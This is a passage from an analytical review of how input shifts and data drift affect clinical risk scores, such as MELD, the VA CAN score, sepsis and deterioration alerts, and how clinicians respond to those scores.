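It is less clear whether this has changed who receives a liver. Among registry patients from 2023 to 2025 with a MELD score above 25, those whose scores fell after correction had been less likely to get a transplant than those whose scores stayed the same. Kaya and colleagues treat this as evidence that the test affects access to transplants, but an inflated score should have made a transplant more likely. Differences in how ill the two groups were may explain the result. The study also compares two methods in use at the same time and does not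 follow a laboratory as it switches from one to the other.

A newer version, MELD 3.0, includes albumin, and here the effect of an error depends on another input. The albumin part of the formula is

(1.85 − 1.83 × ln(creatinine)) × (3.5 − albumin)

with albumin in grams per decilitre. A transplant centre described in *Pre-Transplant Hypoalbuminemia Is Not Associated With Early Key Outcomes* replaced its albumin test in 2008 with one that read 0.56 lower on average, which is more than the drop of 0.4 (4 grams per litre) in the case of the woman with heart failure. The centre considered the difference acceptable for general clinical use and adjusted the normal range. In MELD 3.0, provided that both albumin readings were within the formula's limits, such a change would add about 1 point for a patient with a creatinine of 1.0, 0.3 points at 2.0, and practically nothing at 3.0. The patients' order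 could change although every albumin value had dropped by the same amount.

The difference between these two types of albumin test is often smaller. *Revision of MELD to Include Serum Albumin Improves Prediction of Mortality* cites a survey of 4,433 American laboratories in which the two types differed by 0.1 on a standard sample. That difference would change MELD 3.0 by less than 0.2 points. The article adds that the newer of the centre's two tests may read low in patients on dialysis, so an average from a standard sample may understate the error in some of the sickest patients.

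### Scores built from decision trees

Many newer scores use decision trees instead of one weight per input. A tree sorts patients into groups by questions such as "is albumin below 35 grams per litre?" and assigns the same value to everyone in a group. A gradient-boosted model adds up the values from many small trees, so its predicted risk plotted against albumin looks like a staircase, with flat stretches and a jump at each albumin value where a tree splits.

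Most patients are on a flat stretch of the prediction function, where a small change in an input doesn't change their prediction, as *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) notes. A larger change often moves them across a split. If a model has one split for albumin, at 35 grams per litre, the laboratory's new method moves the woman with heart failure across it, from 36 to 32. Patients who go from 42 to 38 or from 33 to 29 keep the same score. An error that is the same for everyone can therefore change how patients rank, which can change the AUROC.

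The size of the jump depends on the model. With hundreds of trees, the steps are usually small and close together, so the score reacts much like a logistic one. Scores designed for people to read have fewer steps. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) presents a way to build them from simple rules, such as whether the heart's ejection fraction (the share of blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat) is below 50%. In classification tasks, these scores needed on average 60% fewer rules than those from AutoScore, a regression-based method. With fewer rules, each one tends to count for more, so a scanner that reads 3 percentage points lower could noticeably change the score of a patient at 52% but leave the score of a patient at 60% unchanged.

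Very large input errors affect tree-based models less than logistic scores. If the software reads a Celsius temperature as Fahrenheit, the error is more than 60 degrees. A logistic score multiplies that error by the weight for temperature, which can push the risk close to 0 or 100%. A tree-based model puts the patient in its lowest temperature group, where an even lower number would give the same result. The prediction is wrong but may look plausible, which makes the fault harder to notice.

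Scores that don't use decision trees can also jump when an input changes slightly, if their developers sorted the input's values into bands. In the National Early Warning Score, a drop in oxygen saturation from 96% to 95% normally raises the points for that measurement from zero to one.

### What changes on the screen

How noticeable an error is depends on how the software displays the score. If a chart shows whole percentages, the invented patient whose risk went from 8.3% to 10.9% sees her score change from 8% to 11%. If the software shows only a colour, with green below 10% and amber from 10% up, her colour changes from green to amber. A patient whose risk goes from 3% to 4% stays green, although his z rose by the same 0.3. If the software shows her rank among the hospital's patients, her rank stays the same as long as everyone has switched to the new test.

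A patient's trend line rises on the day of their first new result. Scores change at once for patients who have blood taken every day, but an outpatient's score may not change until the next appointment, so the rise in the hospital's average is spread over weeks.

Many displays list the inputs that contributed most to the score. For a logistic score, the software can calculate each contribution as the input's weight times the difference between the patient's value and an average value. The new test adds 0.3 to its own contribution, which may be enough to put it on a list of three reasons and push a genuine one off. If someone later updates the average to include results from the new test, the contribution shrinks and the test may disappear from the list, but the score remains too high.

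An alert usually fires when a patient's score crosses the threshold. In the invented hospital, the switch produces up to 62 additional alerts per 1,000 patients as their new results arrive. The 96 patients already above the threshold also have inflated scores, but they trigger no new alert.

A score can also fall while a patient gets worse. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) examined BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern. For predictions made within the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average risk was 0.18 when the last result for blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, was less than 2 hours old. When the result was more than 22 hours old, the average was 0.01, far too low for patients so close to failure. They conclude that the model partly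 treats a recent test as a sign that doctors are worried, and they warn that clinicians may find the falling score reassuring. The comparison covers 72 patients and averages different predictions, so it does not show how any one patient's score changed over time.

### Scores inside other tools

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how an input shift in one embedded score affects a second model or a machine-written summary that uses the score. Such effects are likely, given how existing tools are designed.

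The health care provider Kaiser Permanente uses the Advance Alert Monitor score to predict transfer to intensive care or unexpected death within the next 12 hours. Its inputs include individual laboratory results, such as sodium and creatinine, and two precomputed indices. LAPS2 summarises how acutely ill the patient is, largely from laboratory results, and COPS2 summarises chronic illness from diagnoses. An error in a laboratory value can therefore enter the score twice, directly and through LAPS2.

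Suppose the invented 10% score also contained such an index, with a weight of 0.02 per point, and the new test raised the index by 10 points. That would add 0.2 to z, on top of the 0.3 the test adds directly. The patient's risk would rise from 8.3% to 13.0%, compared with 10.9% without the index. Someone who looked up only the test's direct weight would underestimate the effect.

The indices also differ in how quickly they reflect a change. According to *Prospective evaluation of social risks, physical function, and cognitive function*, which describes the provider's hospitals in Northern California, the software calculates COPS2 once a month and LAPS2 every hour during a hospital stay. A new laboratory method can therefore affect a patient's scores within hours, while a change in coding may take weeks to affect them, and by then few people will connect the new scores to the coding. The same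 hospitals have another score, for readmission or death after discharge, that also includes chronic illness and acute severity. If more complete coding raises COPS2, both scores can rise. A clinician who sees two high scores may take them for independent warnings, although the same change in coding raised both.

Correcting an index can cause problems for other models that use it. If developers refit the index to match current patients, a second model fitted to the old index receives different numbers, which is an input shift for that model. The problem is smaller if the second model uses only the index's flag, because most patients stay on the same side of the threshold. For those who cross it, the second model's result changes by the flag's full weight.

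A machine-written summary can also become outdated, because its text does not update when the score is corrected. On Tuesday, a language model might write that the woman with heart failure has "a 17% risk of dying within six months" and that her albumin is low. If the laboratory's change comes to light on Thursday and the hospital corrects the score, her chart will show 13% again, but the summary may still say 17%. A later reader cannot tell that this figure is out of date unless the summary dates it. If the summary does not list the score's inputs, the reader may also count the low albumin and the high risk as two separate findings, even though the low albumin accounts for part of the high risk.

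Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard log that would let people trace such a sentence to its source. For every use of a model, including use by another AI system, it records the time, the model's version, the inputs and the output, and it can link the steps of a longer process. A hospital using MedLog could find the albumin value behind the 17%. The physician reading the summary would still need the date and the inputs next to the number, since few people will search a technical log during a ward round.

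## What happened to scores in use when their data shifted

The Boston sepsis models were imitations that no clinician used. The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, by contrast, covers more than 5 million veterans in primary care at the US Veterans Health Administration (VA). It estimates the chance of hospital admission or death within 90 days, and VA software recalculates it every week. The score ranks veterans from 0 to 99, and several VA offices treat those ranked 90 or above as high risk.

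Kolla and colleagues studied this score with 27.8 million observations from 7.2 million veterans. For each year from 2016 to 2020, they took the last score in December and checked who had been hospitalized or died by the following March. Because the VA started using this version of the score only in January 2019, the researchers recalculated every score with the original weights from 2016 data. In the table, the average predicted risk and the outcome rate cover all veterans in the study, while positive predictive value and sensitivity are for a threshold at rank 90. The sensitivities and the 2017 and 2018 positive predictive values are calculated from the published counts.

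| Year of score | Average predicted risk | Outcome rate | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 18.7% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

Positive predictive value held steady for two years and then fell, ending four percentage points lower. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the drop added 18,288 false positives, meaning flagged veterans who neither went into hospital nor died within the 90 days. For comparison, the 2020 scores flagged about 549,000 veterans, of whom about 470,000 were false positives.

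### Why fewer flagged veterans had the outcome

Nineteen inputs had shifted noticeably, mostly between 2019 and 2020, which made them the obvious candidates for causing the drift. They included counts of office visits, telephone consultations and hospital admissions, blood tests such as albumin, vital signs, and the priority status that the VA assigns to veterans. Diagnoses and prescriptions had hardly changed. Kolla and colleagues then retrained the score on 2016 data, first leaving out all the shifted inputs and then leaving them out by type. The drift was no smaller on any measure. In their abstract, they still describe these groups of inputs as significant contributors to the drift.

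The fall in the outcome rate is a much better explanation. For any score,

positive predictive value = sensitivity × outcome rate / share flagged

The VA flags veterans by rank, so it flagged 9.99% of them in both 2016 and 2020. Sensitivity also barely changed. If it had stayed at exactly its 2016 value while the outcome rate fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, positive predictive value would have fallen from 18.2% to 14.4%, which is 3.8 of the 4 points it lost. Even for a perfect score, one that flagged every veteran who had the outcome, positive predictive value would have fallen from 38% to 30%, because a smaller share of veterans had the outcome while the share flagged stayed the same.

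The timing is also evidence against the inputs as the cause. The largest drop in a single year, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came with the scores of December 2019, before the pandemic could have affected any American veteran's tests or visits. Only the end of the following 90 days fell within the pandemic. Kolla and colleagues compared 2016 with 2018, 2019 with 2020, and 2016 with 2020, so none of their comparisons isolates that year's change. The outcome rate fell by a fifth in that year, which seems a large effect for a few weeks of cancelled admissions. They mention fewer admissions during quarantine, better data and a changed mix of patients as possible reasons for such a fall, but did not test these explanations.

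These results don't rule out harm from the input shifts, because the inputs kept in the retrained score carry some of the same information as those left out, and the study did not measure whether the link between inputs and outcome had changed. The figures look very much like a prior shift, which is a change in how common the outcome is. If so, repairing the inputs would have done little to improve positive predictive value. A care team with time to call a tenth of its patients would have found the same share of those at risk as in 2016, but more of its calls would have gone to people who stayed out of hospital.

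AUROC also stayed stable, but calibration did not, and someone who saw only how the score ranked patients would not have noticed the change. By 2020 the average predicted risk was 3.7%, while the outcome rate was 3.0%. Kolla and colleagues found that the predictions were poorly calibrated at the highest risks, where clinicians are most likely to act on them.

### The palliative care indicator

The VA also uses the score to judge its own care. One of its quality indicators is the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit. In Kolla and colleagues' adapted version of this indicator, the share was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020, but the proportion of false positives among flagged veterans who had a visit rose from 61.2% to 69.1%.

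The number of flagged veterans who had a visit and then went into hospital or died fell from about 6,200 in 2018 to 4,700 in 2020, while the number who had a visit but not the outcome rose from about 9,800 to 10,500. In both years, a flagged veteran with a visit was roughly twice as likely to have the outcome as the average flagged veteran. The choice of patients for palliative care therefore seems to have been about as good in 2020 as in 2018, and the lower outcome rate again accounts for most of the change.

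*Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, HMP Global Learning Network's interview with the oncologist and study co-author Ravi Parikh, opens with a summary that calls the rise an increase in false-positive referrals and a sign of misallocated resources. The study cannot support that, because it measured visits and not the decisions behind them. It counted each veteran's first palliative care visit of a calendar year and used the score from December. If both belong to the same year, most of the visits came before the score. Parikh also points out that palliative care can help patients who are not close to death. His concern that the indicator could mislead people who use it to plan services is better founded, because it looked steady while the group behind it changed.

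### A cancer score that flagged too few patients

During the pandemic, a score that predicts death began to miss more of the patients who died. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined a score that estimates the 180-day risk of death for outpatients with cancer at the University of Pennsylvania's clinics. Since January 2019, the clinics had used it to prompt doctors to consider a conversation about the patient's wishes when the risk was 10% or more. The software ran every Thursday for upcoming appointments, using the previous six months of each patient's record.

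The study compared the 14 months before March 2020 with June to December 2020. Its total of 237,336 encounters also included the months in between. The share of encounters at or above the threshold fell from about 35% to 28%. Sensitivity fell from 58.8% to 42.3% based on each patient's first encounter in each period, and from 71.5% to 59.8% based on an encounter picked at random. Age, other illnesses, laboratory values and overall mortality were similar in both periods.

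The main suspected cause was a lack of data. Encounters with no preceding laboratory test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and telemedicine's share of encounters rose from almost zero to 26.4%. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for encounters without tests and 14.0% for those with them. Some of the untested patients were surely healthier, but without blood tests the software also had no abnormal results to count.

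The missing tests account for roughly 0.8 percentage points of the 2.2-point fall in average predicted risk, from 13.2% to 11.0%. If 17.7% of the later encounters had lacked tests instead of 24.1%, and the average risks for encounters with and without tests had stayed the same, the overall average would have been 11.8%. The same calculation for telemedicine gives about 0.2 points, and the two effects overlap. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences, such as how advanced the cancers were, may also have contributed.

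The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), also reports a substantial and sustained decline in the identification of high-risk patients, but no marked decline in calibration or overall discrimination (the ability to rank patients). This is hard to reconcile with the preprint. If the average prediction falls by a sixth and the score stays calibrated, deaths should also fall by about a sixth, yet the preprint describes mortality as similar. Calibration may have declined somewhat, though not markedly, and the preprint notes that the records may have missed some deaths in the later period. The drop in flagged patients is well established, but it is less certain how much less accurate the score had become.

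### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

In the same spring, Epic's sepsis score produced more alerts. The University of Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether alerts had increased. They collected scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case, and counted at most one alert per patient per day at a threshold of 6.

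Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. Alerts rose by 43% even though there were 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later, alerts reached 1,504 a day. The share rose in most of the larger hospitals, but the change varied among the smaller ones.

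Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to cancelled operations, which removed healthier patients, and to the severity of illness among those who remained. Cancellations alone don't explain the whole increase. If the only change had been the absence of 3,525 patients without alerts, the other 6,634 would still have had 953 alerts a day, or 14%. The remaining 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, false alarms, or both.

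The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. COVID-19 can cause sepsis, so many of the alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues argue that accurate alerts can still disrupt care when staff are short, and that hospitals had built their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. The alert count is therefore evidence that the nurses had more alerts to deal with, but not that the score had become less accurate.

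Later studies of sepsis alerts help quantify both sides of Michigan's decision. In 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported a positive predictive value of 14.5% in 31,951 hospital stays, or about six false alerts for every correct one. When Wong and colleagues wrote, no one had reliably shown that such systems improve outcomes. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments had alerts. The meta-analysis did not examine shifts in data, and its result is an association, but it suggests that switching alerts off may lead to more deaths.

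### Surgical scores and laboratory changes

Results from research models at a university hospital in Munich suggest that scores can also get worse when the outcome rate does not change. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024) describes 269 models built on 102,666 surgical cases from 2014 to 2019 to predict death in hospital after an operation. The models' average AUROC fell from 0.92 on patients from January to March 2020 to 0.87 on patients from April and May. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. About 1% of patients died in each period.

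This finding is less certain than it may seem from the number of models, because all 269 were tested on the same 22 deaths in the April and May group. A few unusual deaths could have lowered every result at once. The loss was also brief in an earlier study from the same research group. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AUROC of a tree-based model fell from 0.951 to 0.914 in the first wave and recovered to 0.944 in the second, without any change to the model.

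A more recent surgical score ran inside a live record system. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (2026) reports a statistically significant but modest fall in AUROC compared with the original model. Part of the fall may be because the original data included outpatients, while the live test covered only inpatients.

Laboratory changes like the one in the invented albumin case also occur in real data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) followed 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals and found significant shifts from changes in important laboratory assays, as well as in demographics, hospital types and where patients came from. The study tested a research model, not a score that clinicians were using, and updating that model when its data drifted improved its performance during the pandemic.

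### Scores that held steady

The performance of other scores declined little or not at all over the same years. Handler, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can a 5-to-90-day Mortality Predictor Perform Consistently Across Time*, tested a model that estimates an inpatient's chance of dying between 5 and 90 days after admission. OSF HealthCare, a health system in Illinois, developed it to help staff decide whom to approach first about advance care planning. It uses only 13 inputs, including age, albumin, the number of cancers on the problem list and earlier hospital visits.

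The team compared 47,750 hospital stays from 2018 with 29,062 from eight months of 2021. AUROC was 82% before the pandemic and 81% during it. At a threshold of 12.5%, positive predictive value went from 25% to 26% and sensitivity from 58% to 59%. The results at a threshold of 37.5% were just as close. With this many patients, the study could have detected even a small difference.

However, the comparison leaves out the hardest conditions. It skips 2020, when care changed most abruptly, and includes only patients with at least one laboratory result from between a month and a year before admission. This excludes many of the patients whose missing tests lowered the Pennsylvania scores. The outcome rate also hardly changed (8% in 2018 and 9% in 2021), so positive predictive value would not be expected to fall much. Handler and colleagues found that positive predictive value closely followed the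 death rate across subgroups of patients, with a correlation of 0.79 at the lower threshold. The VA's figures show the same relationship over time.

The choice of inputs may have helped too. A lung cancer model in *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* (2026) uses only information available at diagnosis, which does not depend on how often a patient visits a clinic afterwards. Its predictions of death within 12 months stayed calibrated without adjustment in later patients from a US cancer registry. This too was a research model, and registry data are tidier than data from a live record system.

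### When calibration shifts but usefulness does not

A score can also lose calibration without becoming less useful for decisions. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for this at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. At each, they trained models to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on older records and tested them on records from later years, up to 2021. They simulated live use using only past data, and several of the researchers work for Dedalus, which sells such software.

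No model's AUROC changed significantly from year to year. At the community hospital, the calibration of the delirium and sepsis models shifted at higher predicted risks. At the specialist centre, the sepsis model's calibration shifted slightly. The kidney injury model's calibration stayed stable at both sites. One possible reason is that the team identified kidney injury from laboratory values but delirium and sepsis from discharge codes, which are more likely to be affected by changes in coding policy.

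To judge whether the shifts mattered for decisions, they used decision curve analysis. This method gives a score credit for correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here N is the number of patients and t is the predicted risk at which a clinician would act. Someone who acts at a low risk must consider a false alarm much less harmful than a missed case, so a low t makes the penalty for false alarms small. After adjusting the data so that each condition had the same prevalence in every year, the team found no significant difference in net benefit between any two years at the thresholds of interest.

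Yet at the community hospital, the sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Alerts for delirium and kidney injury rose too. The increase began before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link it to patient records, which contained more observations each year. More documentation probably led to more alerts, although the specialist centre's records also grew and its alert rates stayed level.

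The formula explains how a hospital could have 45% more sepsis alerts without a clear loss of net benefit. At the community hospital's sepsis threshold (t = 2.67%), about 36 false alerts cancel out one correct alert. The increase was 53 alerts per 1,000 patients, of whom 17 had sepsis. Even if all the extra alerts were false, they would cancel out about 1.5 correct ones. A statistical test could easily miss a difference that small. Nurses and doctors would still have had to answer the extra alerts, and the formula reflects that work only if the hospital considers it when choosing t.

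## How clinicians respond to a score, right or wrong

A wrong score affects a patient only if it changes what somebody does, and that depends partly on how clinicians receive the score. An alert can trigger a fixed response, such as sending an emergency team to the bedside. A list can lead clinicians to look first at the patients on it. A number on the screen can change a clinician's estimate of how ill the patient is without prompting any particular action.

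The effect of the albumin error in the case of the woman with heart failure depends on how clinicians use the score. The error raised her score from 13% to 17%, which would trigger an alert set at 15% but not one set at 20%. On a palliative care team's list, she may move ahead of another patient, who then waits longer. If her physician only reads the number, no threshold applies. Suppose he would have put her risk at 10% on his own and settles halfway between his estimate and the score. The error then raises his final estimate from 11.5% to 13.5%. That difference probably won't change his decision about her, but the same error raises his estimate for every patient with a new albumin result.

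### Alerts that call a rapid response team

The Epic Deterioration Index estimates the risk that a hospital inpatient will soon get much worse. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, connected it to the rapid response teams of its 11 hospitals, and Nahass, Hanna and colleagues reported the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. The software recalculates the index every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*.

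The index has green, yellow and red bands, and red starts at 60. When a patient reaches red, the software notifies the response team directly on their mobile devices. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it sends no notification if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that the group first adjusted the alerts because they were too sensitive, then chose to send them to the response team instead of the attending physician or bedside nurse.

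The study covered 23,132 patients who scored 60 or more. The share of their hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% before the change to 37.5% after it, and the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. For patients with scores of 55 to 59, just below the threshold, the adjusted odds of death did not change (odds ratio 0.99).

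A patient who scores 59 is about as ill as one who scores 60, and staff could look up either patient's score. If deaths fell only above the threshold, the most likely reason is therefore the notification. An input shift could then change which patients benefit. A wrong laboratory value could push a score of 58 over the threshold and prompt a visit from the team, while a missing input could pull a score of 61 below it and prevent one. The result for scores of 55 to 59 doesn't show where a hospital should set the threshold. Those patients may have done no better because no notification went out for them, and the study did not try a lower threshold.

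The design compares patients before the change with patients after it, so anything else that changed in between could have contributed to the result. The score itself could have shifted, which would change who is in the group under study. Suppose that 1,000 patients reach a score of 60 in the first period and 231 of them die. In the second period, more complete nursing records raise everyone's score a little, and another 330 patients, 5% of whom die, reach 60. The death rate in the group falls from 23.1% to 18.6%, even though the alerts prevented no deaths.

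The unadjusted odds of death fell by 24%, so the patients in the second period were probably somewhat less ill to begin with. Adjustment removes this difference only as far as the recorded data capture it, and the adjustment may use the same records as the score. The hospital group was also still finishing its move to Epic's record system in 2024, which could have changed how staff entered data. The odds of death did not change at scores of 55 to 59, which is some evidence against a general rise in scores, because such a rise should have brought healthier patients into that band too. This evidence is weaker if few patients in that band died.

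The additional calls alone can hardly explain the fall in deaths. For every 100 high-risk stays, about 12 more had a call. Because 23.1% of these patients had been dying, an 18% reduction in the odds of death corresponds to about three fewer deaths per 100 patients. To achieve that through additional calls alone, the team would have had to save more than a quarter of the additional patients it saw, a larger share than had been dying. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier calls for patients who would have had one anyway. Rutgers Health reports that the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the notifications.

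*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), an earlier study of the same index, covered 9,938 patients on four general medicine units of one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022. It used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, on the assumption that they differ in little except whether the alert fired. The intervention combined alerts with a workflow in which nurses and physicians assessed the patient together. The risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the intervention.

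This estimate applies to patients close to the threshold, whom a small input shift would move across it, so a few points on the score may change what happens to them next. More rapid response calls were the intended effect in New Jersey, whereas on these four units a call counted as a bad outcome that early attention was meant to prevent. A hospital that monitors only the number of calls therefore can't tell whether its alerts are working.

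Stronger evidence that such systems can save lives comes from a cluster-randomised trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch. The trial randomly assigned whole units to have the software or not, so both groups went through the same changes over time. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the early warning system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The software used nurses' documentation in real time, so a new charting template could suddenly change its inputs. The trial's result would hold after such a change only if the software still processed the notes correctly.

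### Lists and reminders in cancer care

The University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics used the 180-day mortality score that later flagged fewer patients during the pandemic. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested whether the score could prompt serious illness conversations, which are structured talks about patients' understanding of their prognosis and what matters most to them. The trial ran from June to November 2019, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. All clinics began with usual care, then groups of clinics switched to the new system in random order, two groups every four weeks.

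Every Thursday, each clinician received an email that compared their number of conversations with their colleagues' and linked to a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week. The list contained the patients with the highest predicted risk, provided it was at least 10%, and described them as patients who might benefit from a conversation. On the morning of the appointment, the clinician also got a text reminder, unless they had opted out for that patient or a conversation had taken place in the past two months. During usual care, the software calculated the same lists but did not show them to anyone.

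Conversations took place in 3.6% of high-risk encounters under usual care and in 15.2% with the new system. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks in all, with 20,506 patients. The increase lasted:

| Encounters with a conversation | Usual care | New system |
|---|---|---|
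| High-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Other patients | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| All patients | 1.3% | 4.4% |

Conversations with patients whom the score had not flagged also became about three times as common. Because there were far more of these patients, they had 752 of the 1,262 conversations under the new system, or 60%. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians got into the habit of thinking about mortality risk. The emails, which counted conversations with all patients, may have had the same effect. A patient whom the score misses still has some chance of a conversation, though a much smaller one than a flagged patient has. Of the 1,417 patients who died by the end of follow-up, the score did not rate 622 as high-risk.

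The trial tested the score, emails and texts together, so it can't show how much the score contributed. Manz and colleagues think that the reminders, which were sent by default, may have been the most powerful part. Sending the same reminders with a list of patients chosen in some other way might have increased conversations just as much, but with different patients, and a count of conversations would not show that difference. The trial is therefore good evidence that clinicians respond to a list, but it provides little evidence about how accurate the list has to be.

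A list of this design combines a 10% threshold with a limit of six patients. An oncologist with ten patients above 10% sees only the top six, much as with a percentile cut-off, while one with three such patients sees all three, as with a fixed threshold. After an input shift, neither oncologist would see which patients had dropped off the list.

The evidence that patients benefited is weaker than the evidence on conversations. Among those who died, 10.4% under usual care and 7.5% with the new system received chemotherapy or a checkpoint inhibitor (a type of immunotherapy) in their last 14 days. Manz and colleagues report adjusted odds 75% lower, but the reduction in the raw figures is only about 30%. The comparison also rests on small numbers, with 24 patients in the usual-care group receiving these treatments in that period. Deaths in hospital, intensive care in the last month and use of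 hospice care did not differ significantly.

Clinicians also varied in how they responded. In Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*, study co-author Ravi Parikh says that a small number of physicians who "really bought into the intervention" accounted for most of the increase. Others doubted the score because it flagged patients they did not consider high-risk. An error in the score would therefore mostly affect patients whose doctors trusted it.

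A later trial had a more modest result. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* randomised groups covering 4,450 patients with a high predicted risk of death to prompts for the clinician, the patient, both or neither. According to the trial report, prompting both brought a marginal improvement in documented conversations compared with an active control. Clinicians who already have some support may have less room for improvement, and patients' readiness to talk also matters.

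### Hospitalists who could disagree with the alert

A doctor who doesn't act on an alert may have judged it wrong or may have had no time. To tell these apart, one health system let hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatient care) mark whether they agreed with each alert. Its software used a deep-learning model to identify inpatients at high risk of death and prompt a conversation about their goals of care. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, analysed 1,830 alerts that received a response between December 2020 and December 2024. The hospitalists disagreed with 15.7% of these alerts.

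Disagreement was more common when patients were younger or less severely ill, and for some diagnoses, including COVID-19. The hospitalists may have realised that the model handled the new disease badly, or they may have been too optimistic about the disease, and the reported association isn't enough to tell which.

To test whether this judgement improved the predictions, the researchers compared two ways of narrowing down the patients who scored 25% or more. One kept only those whose hospitalist agreed with the alert, and the other kept only those who scored 50% or more. Both were only slightly better than chance at separating patients who died within 30 days from those who survived, with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.57. The hospitalists' agreement identified more of the patients who died but was less accurate overall.

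For a yes/no judgement, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of survivors correctly ruled out). An AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57 means that the hospitalists agreed with the alert only about 10 to 14 percentage points more often for patients who died than for those who survived. The test was hard because the model had already removed the patients who were easiest to classify, but the remaining patients are the ones for whom a hospital would want clinicians to catch the model's mistakes.

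Patients were much more likely to have a documented conversation, a referral to palliative care or a change in their resuscitation instructions if the hospitalist had agreed with the alert. Saleska and colleagues call agreement critical for prompting these actions. Agreement could also mean that the doctor was already planning them, and statistical weighting can't fully rule that out.

In *From Algorithm to Action*, Johnson, Cottingham and colleagues interviewed 25 hospitalists at an academic health centre about mortality scores. The hospitalists trusted a score more when they understood the reason for it and when it matched their own assessment. Comparing a score with their own assessment is a sensible way for doctors to spot one that is wildly wrong, but it offers little protection against an error that fits what they already believe, such as a falsely raised score for a woman of 78 with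 heart failure.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can rarely tell whether a real alert is right when it appears, so they use experiments in which they control the advice. In the most relevant one, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, together with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease each were to be the cause. In some cases they also saw an AI model's estimates, and in some of those the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

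The 457 clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements without AI. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3, about four times as much. On these figures, clinicians would be more accurate without a model if its estimates were biased like this in more than about one case in five.

The researchers also randomised the clinicians to see the estimates with or without an explanation, a picture that marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations showed that the biased model relied on features of the image unrelated to the disease, but most clinicians evidently did not use this clue.

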